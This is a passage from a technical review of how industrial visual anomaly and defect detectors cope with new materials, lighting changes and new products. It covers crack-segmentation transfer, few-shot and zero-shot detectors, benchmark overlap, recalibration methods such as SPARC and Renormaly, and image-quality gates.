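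Training on the new surface may not be enough either if sound parts have marks that look like damage. Ashraf (2026), in *Visual Anomaly Detection in Production Line*, trained the anomaly detector SimpleNet on 340 photographs of sound, polished steel sleeves. The same software had an AUROC of at least 99.9% on leather, zippers and metal nuts from MVTec AD, but only 53% on the sleeves, barely better than chance. Changes to the training raised this to 80%. Many sound sleeves had dark specks, machining marks or bands of reflected light, so the detector learned to accept marks much like the small dents it was supposed to find. The test included only ten sound sleeves, so both figures for the sleeves are rough.

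### Crack models on asphalt, concrete and stone

Cracks are a good test of whether a model can work on a new material, because they appear as thin, dark lines on many surfaces. Cracks in steel are harder to study than cracks in roads because there is less public data. *Mamba meets crack segmentation* (2024) counted only one public dataset of cracks in steel, while most of the others showed asphalt or concrete.

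*CrackSegFlow* (2026) trained the same model on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other four. Four of the five datasets show road surfaces, mainly asphalt, and the fifth, S2DS, shows concrete. The scores are pixel-level F1.

| Training dataset | Average F1 on the other road datasets | F1 on concrete |
|---|---|---|
| CrackTree260 (road) | 47.5% | 38.7% |
| CRACK500 (road) | 45.0% | 53.7% |
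| CrackLS315 (road) | 48.1% | 38.7% |
| CFD (road) | 30.8% | 39.6% |
| S2DS (concrete) | 39.3% | – |

Models averaged about 63% when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but scored much lower on new datasets. The material was not the main cause of the drop, since two of the four road models did better on concrete than on other roads. The worst scores, both 18.5%, came from testing the CFD model on two other road datasets.

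Part of the loss comes from how people labelled the cracks. In CrackTree260 and CrackLS315, the labelled line is one pixel wide however wide the crack is. A model that correctly marks the full width of a four-pixel-wide crack has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 25%, for an F1 of 40%.

The researchers also trained models on artificial images that kept the surface appearance of the original dataset but imitated the crack shapes in the new dataset. Average F1 on new datasets rose from 42.1% to 56.9%, even though the models had not seen the new surface. The larger number of training images may explain some of the gain.

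Scoring rules also affect the reported results. In *Coarse-to-Fine Crack Cue for Robust Crack Detection*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained three models on CrackTree260. They counted a predicted pixel as correct if it was within three pixels of the labelled line, and they used whichever threshold worked best on each test dataset.

| Model | F1 on road, ordinary light | F1 on road, laser light | F1 on stone |
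|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCrack | 94.9% | 84.8% | 90.5% |
| U-Net | 93.7% | 79.0% | 88.4% |
| CrackFormer | 93.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

The laser-lit road images are from CrackLS315. For the same move from CrackTree260 to CrackLS315, *CrackSegFlow* reported 42.8%, using stricter scoring and a different model. For DeepCrack and U-Net, stone was easier than a road in unfamiliar light. CrackFormer lost far more on stone, so the loss on a new material also depends on the model. The stone test was also easier than field work because the scoring ignored everything in the image except the stone.

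Training on many materials might help. *Inspect Any Crack* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) describes a model trained on images of asphalt, concrete, ceramic, masonry and steel. The model had an F1 of 62.5% on test images from the same collection and averaged 69.9% on three datasets it had not seen, probably because those datasets were easier. The three datasets contained no new materials, so the test can't show how the model would perform on, say, a composite.

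Older studies found the same weakness. *Crack Detection as a Weakly-Supervised Problem* (2020) reported that models did 13.4% worse on average outside their training dataset. In *NHA12D* (2022), some models trained on public images missed obvious cracks in new photographs of asphalt.

### Can a few pictures teach a system a new defect?

An ordinary defect detector has a fixed list of defect types. *UniSpector* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) works from example pictures instead, so it can look for a new type of defect without retraining. The user marks the defect in a few photographs, usually five. The network converts each marked area into a list of numbers that describes how the area looks and how fine its texture is. The texture measure ignores direction, so a scratch gives a similar result whichever way it runs. The network then averages the lists, compares the result with regions of a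 new image and marks the regions that match.

Kim and colleagues at LG Energy Solution trained UniSpector on some of the defect types in four datasets, then tested it on the remaining types and on three datasets it had never seen. The table gives average precision at an overlap of 0.5.

| Test | Dataset | UniSpector | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defect types, familiar dataset | Real-IAD | 69.1% | 25.1% |
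| | MagneticTile | 63.3% | 49.0% |
| | MVTec AD | 53.5% | 26.9% |
| | GC10 | 38.2% | 32.4% |
| New dataset | VisA | 32.8% | 17.7% |
| | VISION | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| | 3CAD | 14.1% | 4.9% |

UniSpector was the best method on every dataset, but its average score fell from 56% on familiar datasets to 21% on new ones. When Kim and colleagues trained it on every defect type in Real-IAD, it scored 90%, about the same as ordinary defect detectors.

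Even the "new" defect types may resemble defects in the training data. Each of Real-IAD's 111 categories pairs one of 30 products with one of eight kinds of damage, such as scratches or pits. Training used 83 of these pairs, so a scratch on one product could count as new even if the training data included scratches on others.

Training on similar materials did not guarantee success either. The training images included steel sheet and magnetic tiles, yet UniSpector did worse on the aluminium, iron and copper parts in 3CAD than on VisA, which includes candles and macaroni. Kim and colleagues attribute this to differences in lighting, texture and camera conditions. Tests that move a model directly between metal, textiles and composites, with everything else held constant, are hard to find.

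The results also can't show how often UniSpector would mistake a harmless weld or grain pattern for a defect. Every test image contained a defect, because Kim and colleagues left out the images of sound parts.

### Inspecting with words or reference photographs

Zero-shot detectors inspect a product without any example images of it. Few-shot detectors get a handful, usually of sound parts.

WinCLIP is a zero-shot detector based on CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP converts pictures and text into lists of numbers, and a picture's list resembles the list for a caption that fits it. WinCLIP compares image regions of several sizes with descriptions such as "a photo of a flawless metal plate" and "a photo of a damaged metal plate", and gives a high anomaly score to regions that are closer to the "damaged" description.

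The differences in similarity can be tiny. Suppose a scratched region has a similarity of 0.26 to the damaged description and 0.24 to the flawless one. CLIP typically multiplies similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so the difference becomes 2 and the probability of damage is e²/(1 + e²), or 88%. Rough but harmless grain with similarities of 0.255 and 0.245 would still get a 73% probability of damage.

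Someone also has to write the descriptions, and damage looks different on brushed steel than on knitted fabric. AnomalyCLIP replaces these descriptions with learned ones that represent normal and damaged objects in general. It learns them from labelled images of other products, so it may do poorly if damage to the new material looks very different from the damage in those images.

Describing defects in text can work very badly when the system has to draw a box around each one. In tests by Kim and colleagues, GroundingDINO and YOLO-World, two detectors that take written descriptions, never scored above 1.7% on the new datasets. Many industrial defects are hard to describe, even for experts.

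Reference photographs of the new surface avoid this problem. AnomalyDINO, a few-shot detector, works much like PatchCore but fills its bank from only a few such photographs. Its features come from DINOv2, a network that Meta trained on unlabelled images. For the painted bracket, the bank might hold one patch of sound paint at (2, 9). Another sound patch at (2, 8) scores 1, while the crack at (6, 8) scores 4.12. With a threshold of 2, the system accepts the sound paint and flags the crack.

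A few reference photographs can't show every normal feature of a surface. If none of them includes a weld, the system may flag every weld. The photographs should therefore cover the surface's known harmless features, not just its cleanest part.

### Had the model already seen the test products?

A test on "unseen" products is only meaningful if the model wasn't trained on them, and mistakes are easy to make with small datasets. Ashraf accidentally moved some training images of sound sleeves into the test set, and the AUROC rose substantially. For example, suppose ten sound sleeves give an AUROC of 53%, and a tester adds five that the detector has memorised. If these five score below every defective sleeve, the AUROC becomes (10 × 53 + 5 × 100) / 15 = 69%, although the detector hasn't improved.

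Large training collections often include smaller datasets, so a dataset that seems new to a system may already be part of its training data. *Deep Learning for Crack Detection* (2025) had to remove the DeepCrack dataset's images from a larger training collection before using DeepCrack as an unseen test.

The largest inspection collections now overlap with the main tests. *MMR-AD* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combines 127,137 images from 14 public datasets for training and testing multimodal models, which accept both images and text. The 14 datasets include all four sources of MMAD, the best-known inspection test for such models. A model tuned on the whole collection would therefore have trained on the products in MMAD. Yao and colleagues suggest training on some of the datasets and testing on the rest.

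UniSpector's tuning data did not include the three new datasets, so its tests on them were properly separate from the tuning data. But its tests on new defect types used datasets, and often products, that the model had already trained on.

Pretraining data is harder to check. CLIP and general-purpose multimodal models learn from huge collections of web images, and MVTec AD has been public since 2019, so outsiders usually can't rule out that the pretraining data included its test images, perhaps with their labels. A factory can avoid this problem by testing on its own unpublished photographs.

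### How well do general-purpose models inspect?

MMAD has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 images. The questions cover seven tasks, including deciding whether a part is defective, naming the defect and locating it. Two of the tasks are about the product rather than the defect.

In *Inspect Before You Decide*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. With each test image, they gave it one photograph of a defect-free product for comparison. Its average accuracy over the seven tasks was 74.5%.

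They then let the model look more closely, without retraining it. The model first answers from the whole image and names up to three places to check. A second model finds those places, and the search examines up to 16 further regions, some closer up and some with more of the surroundings. Qwen rates each view from 0 to 1 for how clear it is (V), how strongly it suggests a defect (A) and how strongly it suggests a normal surface (N). The software combines the ratings:

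evidence = V × (A − N)

A scratch seen clearly, with V at 0.9, might score 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.63. The same scratch in a poor view, with V at 0.3, would score 0.21. The software discards views that score between −0.4 and 0.4 and shows the model up to three of the rest, after which the model may change its answer.

Average accuracy rose to 81.4%, with gains of 13.7 points in naming defects and 11.3 in locating them. The comparison included GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, and the search method gave the best results in most settings tested. Some of the original errors evidently occurred because the model did not inspect the images closely enough. The model still rates its own evidence, though, so if it mistakes harmless grain for a scratch in the close-up, the search may reinforce the error.

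An accuracy of 81.4% on MMAD is not a detection rate, because the average includes questions about what the product is, and roughly 61% of the images show a defect, far more than on a normal production line. Arunan and colleagues also criticise the multiple-choice format, because a real inspector doesn't get a list of possible answers. Yao and colleagues checked about 190,000 images from public datasets by hand and found many with wrong or unclear labels.

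Other comparisons used small models or ones that are now old. Yao and colleagues tested models including the Gemini 2.5 series and found that they fell far short of industrial requirements, especially in locating defects exactly. *M3-AD* (2026) included GPT-5.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are built for low cost. In *IAD-R1* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a model with only half a billion parameters, tuned for inspection, outperformed GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 on products that were not in its tuning data. These scores are weak evidence about the largest models available now, but the *IAD-R1* result shows that a small model tuned for inspection could beat a much larger general one.

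### What does a system forget when it learns a new product?

Once a factory has sound images of a new product, it can train the detector on them. But training changes internal numbers that the detector also uses for older products, so the detector may get worse at inspecting those.

In *InCLAD*, Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo (2026) measured this loss. They trained nine anomaly detectors on one product after another, using only defect-free images, and retested each detector on all the earlier products after every step. In the basic version, each detector trained only on the newest product. In the version with memory, most detectors also trained on some saved images of older products, while the others stored a separate description of each product.

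| Sequence of products | Average AUROC, basic | Average AUROC, with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences from a single dataset | 58.8% | 73.7% |
| 27 products from five datasets, easiest first | 52.6% | 79.2% |
| 27 products from five datasets, hardest first | 55.2% | 78.5% |

The averages cover every test during the sequence. Without memory, the detectors were close to guessing after 27 products. The 27-product results come from only the three detectors that did best on the single datasets, so they can't be compared directly with the first row.

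Marcjan and colleagues also report backward transfer, the average change in a product's AUROC from just after the detector learns that product to after it has learned later ones. On one sequence of three products, backward transfer was −28.9 points without memory and −4.6 points with it.

Without memory, measured forgetting on the 27-product sequence was only −2.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average AUROC of 52.6%. The published formula implies that the detectors scored only about 55% on products they had just learned, yet Marcjan and colleagues describe these scores as often strong. The −2.6 figure probably understates the forgetting, and the AUROC is a safer guide.

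The order of products also matters. With memory, the average AUROC on the single-dataset sequences was 76.4% when the easiest product came first and 70.8% when the hardest came first.

PatchCore doesn't retrain its feature network, so it forgets only if it discards old patches. The version in InCLAD keeps a separate bank for each product but limits the combined size of the older banks to a quarter of the newest bank's size. By the fifteenth product, each older bank is less than 2% of the newest one's size. The system inspects each image using the bank that matches it best. This could hide a defect, because a part that missed its coating might match the bank for an uncoated product.

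A factory can avoid both problems if it knows which product is in front of the camera, for example from a barcode. It can then keep a full bank for each product and select the right one, though this takes more storage. If it retrains a shared detector instead, it should retest the older products, including known defective parts, before using the update.

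## Which methods make inspection more robust?

Engineers can steady the photographs, train the system on more varied ones, give it better features or adjust it after conditions change.

### Steadying the light and the camera

The simplest remedy is to prevent the shift. Suppose a lamp gives a circuit board 1,000 lux and daylight adds between 0 and 400 lux over the day, so the brightness varies by up to 40%. A shroud that blocks 90% of the daylight cuts this to 4%. A lamp ten times as bright, with a tenth of the exposure time, achieves the same reduction without an enclosure. A jig that holds the part still is also useful, because small movements reduced PatchCore's performance more than daylight did on the RobustAD circuit boards.

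Taking several photographs of a part can reveal defects that a single photograph would miss. On a surface with both pale metal and dark oxide, a short exposure suits the metal and a long one suits the oxide. Some cracks are hard to see when lit from a particular direction, and taking separate photographs under two spotlights at right angles makes it less likely that a crack will be hard to see in both. If both spotlights are on at once, glare from one can hide what the other reveals. The part has to stay still between shots, and the detection threshold has to allow for the extra chances of a false call that come with more images.

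There are few good measurements of how much this helps. In the M2AD tests, AUROC rose by about five points when the researchers combined ten lighting conditions, but they also enlarged the images.

### Training on altered images

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as darker or blurrier ones. The alterations should match what the camera can produce. If blur erases a scratch but the image is still labeled "scratch", the detector learns to report scratches on sound metal. Training an anomaly detector on altered images of sound parts can also make it miss faint defects, as with the artificial water stains.

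Efe and Temizel tested how training with changes in brightness and zoom affected their classifier, which looks for missing or wrongly combined parts. With those changes, its AUROC was 94.9% on unaltered images and 94.1% on altered ones. Without them, it was 93.2% and 92.5%. The augmentation improved performance on both sets of images, but AUROC fell by almost the same amount on altered images either way. Both versions also trained on blur and noise, which may have contributed to their robustness.

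Some detectors learn features that are meant to stay the same across altered copies of an image. In *Renormaly*, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, GNL and FiCo, with PatchCore under real changes in conditions. GNL did only slightly better than PatchCore, with an AUROC of 74.7% versus 71.1% on AeBAD-S and 71.3% versus 70.8% on RobustAD. FiCo did worse than PatchCore on both datasets.

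### Do newer pretrained networks help?

Cao and colleagues built the same kind of anomaly detector on several pretrained feature networks. These are the AUROCs before any correction for the new conditions:

| Feature network | What it learned from | AeBAD-S | RobustAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Labelled photographs | 62.4% | 52.8% |
| WRN-50 | Labelled photographs | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 75.5% | 54.9% |
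| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 78.3% | 75.8% |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 84.1% | 83.0% |

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, did best on both datasets. A large training set is not enough, since CLIP did much worse than the older WRN-50 on RobustAD. Some of the networks also used different image sizes, which may explain part of the gap.

The advantage doesn't hold on every dataset. When Han and colleagues changed the feature network inside PatchCore, DINOv3 had a higher AUROC than the older ResNet-50 on AeBAD-S (76.6% against 65.5%). On MVTec AD 2, DINOv3 scored slightly lower (65.2% against 68.6%) but outlined defects better. Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained INP-Former, which uses DINOv2 features, on MVTec AD 2 and got an AUROC of at most 65.8%.

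Cutting out irrelevant background can also help. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures, and the scores of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 points. Finding the part in the image first and then inspecting only that region reduced the drop.

### SuperADD and the VAND 4.0 challenge

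The VAND 4.0 challenge, held at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2026, tested how well these techniques work together. Entrants trained their models only on images of defect-free products from MVTec AD 2. They had to use the same design and settings for all eight products, because many successful entries in 2025 had been tuned separately for each product. The organisers ranked entries by pixel-level F1 in regular and in mixed lighting, then averaged the two ranks. The VAND 4.0 workshop (2026) also offered about $6,000 for the best trade-off between efficiency and performance, twice the prize for the best performance.

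*SuperADD*, an entry from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, builds on PatchCore and uses DINOv3 features. It raises or lowers the brightness of the training images by up to 20% before storing their features. It sets its threshold without labelled defects, by holding back an eighth of the training images and taking 1.3 to 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the scores on those images.

The table compares its F1 scores with those of ISVL, the 2025 winner.

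| Product | SuperADD, regular | SuperADD, mixed | ISVL, regular | ISVL, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric | 88.5% | 86.1% | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| Vials | 64.4% | 63.5% | 44.0% | 42.1% |
| Sheet metal | 55.7% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Wall plugs | 26.4% | 18.4% | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| Cans | 11.6% | 0.4% | 17.0% | 9.2% |
| Average of all eight | 57.4% | 54.4% | 53.8% | 51.4% |

SuperADD has a better average score than ISVL, but mixed lighting lowered the two scores by about the same amount (5% for SuperADD and 4% for ISVL), so SuperADD improved accuracy more than robustness. It also failed almost completely on cans in mixed lighting, though its average doesn't show this. A factory that makes cans therefore can't use it, however well it does on fabric.

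These were the highest average scores in the paper's comparison, which did not include other 2026 entries. MVTec (2026) planned to reopen its benchmark server on May 22, after the judging, so newer systems may since have scored higher.

SuperADD needs no training, so it is quick to set up for a new product, but the paper doesn't report how long an inspection takes. Its tiling formula splits a photograph of 2,448 × 2,048 pixels into 12 overlapping tiles, and each tile has to pass through a network with about 840 million parameters. A factory should time this on its own hardware before relying on it for a fast production line.

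### Missing and misplaced parts

SuperADD often fails to detect that a part is missing, for example when a vial is empty. Researchers call these defects logical anomalies. Every patch of the image may look normal, but the product breaks a rule about which parts belong where.

In the earlier tests by Efe and Temizel, the logical-anomaly detectors CSAD and SALAD lost about 30 points of AUROC when brightness or zoom changed. The tests also show which losses a new threshold could fix, because Efe and Temizel scored the detectors on unaltered images, on each type of altered image separately, and on a mixture.

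| Detector | Unaltered | Each alteration separately (average) | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |
| Classifier trained without brightness or zoom changes | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% |

SALAD's biggest loss in performance comes from mixing the conditions. It still ranks dark images fairly well against each other, but darkness raises all their scores. A factory that monitors its lighting could therefore use a separate threshold for each condition. Most of CSAD's loss occurs even within a single condition, so changing the threshold can't fix it. For CSAD, Efe and Temizel recommend keeping the conditions as close as possible to those in training.

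Efe and Temizel's own classifier avoids most of the problem by learning what faults look like. A person describes the correct product, for example a box with one pushpin in each compartment. A language model suggests ways to break the rules, such as two pushpins in one compartment, and an image editor applies them to photographs of fault-free products. People check the results with help from another model. The classifier then learns to tell the edited images from the originals. Efe and Temizel think this may work because both kinds of image share the same lighting, so a change in lighting affects the evidence for both kinds.

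On unaltered images, even the better version of the classifier scores 1.5 to 2.8 points below SALAD and CSAD, so those may be preferable on a tightly controlled line. The classifier may also miss faults that nobody thought to describe. All the alterations were simulated, so its robustness to real changes is unproven. *VID-AD* (2026) introduces a dataset for testing logical anomaly detection amid visual distractions.

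### Updating the examples of sound parts

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model, or its internal statistics, to the images it receives in use. It can work only if the features still distinguish defects from sound surfaces after the change. Cao and colleagues tested this on RobustAD with simple detectors that, like PatchCore, compare image patches with stored ones. They did not change the feature network and rebuilt only the stored examples, using 16 sound images from the new conditions.

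Recovery is the share of the lost AUROC that the new examples restored. If a detector falls from 95% to 60% and the new examples bring it back to 93%, it has recovered 33 of 35 points, or 94%. The tests covered four feature networks and counted only cases where the change had lowered AUROC by at least five points. Median recovery was between 93% and 99%, depending on the network, and recovery was below half in only one of 40 cases. So in most of these failures, the features still contained the evidence, but the stored examples were out of date.

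This is encouraging for factories, because collecting 16 sound parts after a lamp change is much easier than collecting 16 defective ones. The methods below are designed to work with fewer sound parts.

### SPARC, step by step

SPARC, by Han and colleagues, corrects the features before the detector scores them. It needs between two and eight images of parts that someone has verified as sound, taken under the new conditions. It then works as follows:

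1. The unchanged feature network divides each calibration image into a grid of patches and converts each patch into a feature.
2. At each grid position, SPARC averages the features from the calibration images. Call this average *μ*.
3. It subtracts *μ* from each feature and finds the directions in which the images differ. With *k* images there are at most *k* − 1 such directions, because the differences add up to zero. A matrix *V* holds these directions.
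4. It corrects each new feature *f* at that position by removing its deviation along those directions: corrected *f* = *f* − *VV*ᵀ(*f* − *μ*).
5. It applies the same correction to the features from the original training images, and the detector rebuilds its memory bank from them.

Suppose a flickering lamp changes the first number of a plain-metal feature. Two calibration images give (4, 2) and (8, 2), so *μ* is (6, 2) and the images differ only in the first number. SPARC therefore sets the first number of every feature at that position to 6. With stored plain metal at (2, 2) and (3, 2), two new patches score as follows:

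| New patch | Feature | Score before | Corrected feature | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound metal | (11, 3) | 8.06 | (6, 3) | 1.00 |
| Crack | (10, 6) | 8.06 | (6, 6) | 4.00 |

Before the correction the two are indistinguishable. Afterwards, a threshold of 2 separates them.

Under this formula, SPARC would completely erase a defect that changes only the first number. It also does not correct any change that all the calibration images share. If the new lamp also added 5 to the second number of every patch, the sound metal would still be 6 away from the stored metal, and the system would reject it. The calibration images therefore need to include the variation the system will encounter. The part has to appear in roughly the same place each time, because each grid position has its own correction.

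### Does SPARC work on new parts?

Han and colleagues added SPARC to several detectors, using eight calibration images. The table shows AUROC before and after. MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S include deliberate changes in conditions, while VisA and RAD don't.

| Detector | MVTec AD 2 | AeBAD-S | VisA | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 68.7% → 83.6% | 64.1% → 66.3% | 94.3% → 93.9% | 92.1% → 96.2% |
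| AnomalyDINO | 71.7% → 82.0% | 71.7% → 73.5% | 95.3% → 93.7% | 97.2% → 97.0% |
| SubspaceAD | 70.9% → 85.8% | 73.6% → 88.1% | 98.1% → 98.2% | 96.3% → 96.4% |

The losses without a deliberate shift are small, at most 1.6 points here. The large gains on MVTec AD 2 may be overstated because that dataset shows the same scenes in several lightings. SPARC could calibrate on a photograph of one scene and then be tested on the same scene in different light.

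Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test without any scene that appeared in the calibration images. PatchCore's gain fell from 14.8 points to 0.6, AnomalyDINO's from 10.3 to 0.7 and SubspaceAD's from 14.9 to 5.4. The smaller gains are the better guide for a production line, where every part is new. The larger gains may be relevant to a camera that inspects the same structure repeatedly.

Some networks rescale their features using the average and spread seen in training. Han and colleagues tried a simpler adjustment than SPARC, blending these statistics with those from the same eight images. Averaged over three detectors on the two shifted datasets, this raised AU-PRO by 4.0 points, against 3.4 for SPARC, but raised AUROC by only 1.5 points, against 12.9. These figures come from the original test, which allowed repeated scenes.

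### Renormaly and GNL

*Renormaly* can be set up without photographs of parts under the new conditions. It alters the brightness, colour and background of training images of defect-free parts in software and records the directions in which their features move. For each new image, it measures how far a typical patch deviates in each of these directions. If the typical deviation was 2 in training and is 6 in the new image, it divides every patch's deviation in that direction by 3. Defect-free metal goes from 6 to 2 and a scratch goes from 12 to 4, so the scratch still stands out. Removing the deviation completely, as SPARC does, reduced Renormaly's AUROC by one to two points.

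If Renormaly is given defect-free images from the new conditions, it also corrects the shift that those images share, which SPARC does not. One to four images give only a rough estimate of the shift, so Renormaly applies less of the correction when the estimate is noisy.

The table shows AUROC with no new sound images and with four. The averages include a few test sets without a shift.

| Detector | AeBAD-S, none | AeBAD-S, four | RobustAD, none | RobustAD, four |
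|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 71.1% | 73.1% | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| GNL | 74.7% | 80.2% | 71.3% | 85.8% |
| Dinomaly | 79.5% | 87.3% | 73.4% | 88.5% |
| Renormaly, correction off | 84.1% | – | 83.0% | – |
| Renormaly | 87.6% | 91.7% | 85.4% | 91.3% |

Renormaly performs best in every comparison, but when it has no new images, most of its lead comes from the underlying detector, which uses DINOv3. The correction adds 3.5 points on AeBAD-S and 2.4 on RobustAD. With four new defect-free images, the total gain is about eight points on each dataset.

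On ordinary benchmarks, Renormaly's AUROC matched the best other detector's on VisA, was slightly higher on Real-IAD and was half a point lower on MVTec AD. Because these comparisons are with other detectors, they don't show how much, if at all, the correction lowers AUROC on unshifted images.

These results don't allow a fair ranking of Renormaly against SPARC. PatchCore alone scored 71.1% on AeBAD-S in one paper and 64.1% in the other, so the test set-ups clearly differ.

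GNL, which the *Renormaly* comparison calls ADShift, is the normalisation method that Pemula and colleagues tested when they introduced RobustAD. It trains on altered images and aligns the features of each test image with those of the training images. On packets in shadow it had an AUROC of 95.3%, against 84.3% for PatchCore. On circuit boards in new daylight it fell from almost 100% to 20.2%, while RD4AD, which makes no such adjustment, fell to 57.4%. Doubling the width and height of GNL's input images raised its score on those boards to 71.5%. On unshifted images GNL scored no lower than RD4AD, so a test under the original conditions would not have revealed the failure.

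### What if the calibration images contain defects?

The main objection to adaptation is that the system may learn to treat defects as normal. In the SPARC example, suppose one calibration image shows no defect, at (4, 2), and the other shows a crack, at (4, 6). The images differ in the second number, so SPARC removes the evidence that identifies a crack.

Han and colleagues tested this on MVTec AD 2 by replacing some of the eight defect-free images with defective ones. The table shows how much using SPARC changed the score.

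| Defective images among the eight | PatchCore, AUROC | SubspaceAD, AUROC | PatchCore, AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +14.8 | +14.9 | +2.9 |
| 1 | +11.7 | +11.5 | +1.2 |
| 2 | +8.0 | +8.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | +2.6 | +3.5 | −2.1 |
| 4 | −1.7 | +0.5 | −4.2 |

One defective calibration image lowered AUROC by about three points in a test that allowed repeated scenes. PatchCore gained only 0.6 points from SPARC on new scenes, so a single defective image might be enough to make SPARC harmful there. The averages could also hide a failure to detect the particular defect in the calibration images.

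SPARC corrects each grid position separately, so a stray scratch mainly hides later defects in the same place. A worn tool that scratches every part in the same place is a more serious problem. In a PatchCore bank, however, one stored patch of damaged metal can hide similar damage anywhere on the part.

Even with perfect calibration images, SPARC can remove part of the signal that marks a defect. On MVTec AD 2, about 12% of the squared deviation of defective patches lay in the directions that SPARC removes, 26 times what chance would predict. The correction still helped on average because it removed more of the harmless variation.

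The main safeguard in both papers is a person verifying that the calibration parts are sound. Han and colleagues suggest that a factory with few defects might skip this step and use the first images of a new lot, but they haven't tested this on an unfiltered stream of parts. If 1% of parts are defective and the defects are independent, a set of eight unchecked images has a 7.7% chance of including at least one defect. But a tool fault or a bad batch of metal could make all eight parts defective.

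*Renormaly* needs no new images, so it has no calibration set that defects could contaminate. It also bases its correction on the typical patch, so a small defect has little effect on the correction. That protection disappears if the defect covers more than half of the image, as a wrong coating might.

As after a lamp change, the factory should also test the recalibrated system on known defective parts.

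### Why is it hard to approve a system that changes?

Approval usually applies to a fixed version of an inspection system. Nuclear qualification, for example, relies on frozen software. An evaluator measures the detection and false-call rates of one combination of feature network, stored examples and threshold. Recalibration can change the score of every image. In the SPARC example, the same crack scored 8.06 before recalibration and 4.00 after. A factory that recalibrates for each of 50 lots a year is in effect using 50 versions, only one of which the evaluator has tested.

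The published results don't show whether the old threshold remains valid. The papers on SPARC and Renormaly report only measures such as AUROC, AU-PRO and maximum F1, which can stay the same while the false-call rate at that threshold changes.

Some kinds of adaptation are easier to approve than others. Without new images, Renormaly applies a fixed calculation to each photograph, so the same photograph always gets the same score and an evaluator can test it like any other software. MuSc is a detector that is much harder to approve because it compares the images in a batch with one another. The same part could pass in one batch and fail in the next, and a defect shared by the whole batch could look normal.

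SPARC is in between, because it changes once per lot and then stays fixed. The whole correction consists of the averages and directions, which the factory can save to reproduce any verdict later. An evaluator could in principle approve the recalibration procedure instead of a single version. The approval would have to specify who verifies the calibration parts, how far the correction may move the scores, and which known defects the system must find before it goes back into use.

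## How can a system recognise an image it cannot judge, and what should it do then?

A factory can recalibrate its system only after someone notices that conditions have changed. Until then, the detector gives every photograph a score, even one taken through a fogged lens. Graceful degradation is a gradual, detectable loss of performance that leads to a safe fallback. An inspection system can achieve this by running a series of checks on each image, each of which can fail in a different way, before it accepts the image, retakes it, refers it to a person or stops the line.

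| Check | Meant to catch | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | Blur, darkness, glare | A smooth plate has few edges, so a sharp photograph of it can look blurred |
| Coverage | Mud, covers, deep shadow | A map based only on camera positions counts a muddy wall as seen |
| Resemblance to the training images | A new finish or material | A blurred crack can resemble sound metal |
| Uncertainty | Borderline marks | The model can be confident and wrong |

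These checks can't replace one another. A quality check can reject a blurred photograph that scores like one of a sound part, but it passes a sharp photograph of a newly painted bracket, which only the resemblance check can catch.

### Quality gates

A quality gate is a small, fast program that checks each photograph before the main model processes it. *Edges Before Embeddings* (2026) describes one that checks for blur and can pass the image, reject it or abstain. Its results come from one collection of motion-blurred photographs and a single training run. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (2026) describes a gate for crop photographs that makes ten checks, including focus, lighting and obstruction. This gate uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that can give different answers for the same image. The paper proposes training a cheaper model to copy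 those answers, but that model could copy the mistakes too.

Neither gate was built for industrial inspection, and it is hard to find measurements of how many bad images a gate catches on a production line or how many good ones it rejects. A factory would have to measure both rates itself, and it should set the gate's limit by how well the detector performs. If a drone's detector meets its performance target only up to 2 pixels of motion blur, the gate should reject any image with more blur, even if it looks fine to a person.

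A gate can accept a high share of images overall while turning away most images of defective parts. If 1% of parts are defective and the gate accepts 90% of the images of sound parts but only 20% of those of defective parts, it accepts 0.99 × 90% + 0.01 × 20% = 89.3% overall. *SafeRestore* (2026), a method for deciding when to use software-restored industrial images, calculates the shares for sound and defective parts separately. If the system accepts no images in a category that the test has to cover, the method counts this as a failed test, not as zero errors.

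Retaking a rejected photograph is worthwhile if something will be different the second time. The second photograph may be sharp if vibration blurred the first, but glare from a fixed lamp will appear in the same place again. The decision to retake should also depend on image quality, not on the verdict. If the system retakes every photograph in which it found a defect and trusts only the second result, it has to find the defect twice. If it has a 95% chance of detecting the defect in each photograph and the results are independent, its overall detection rate falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

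### Is the surface unfamiliar or defective?

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when a mistake is likely, for example because a mark could be a scratch or a crack. Novelty rejection applies when the input is very unlike the training data. Methods for recognising such inputs are called out-of-distribution detection.

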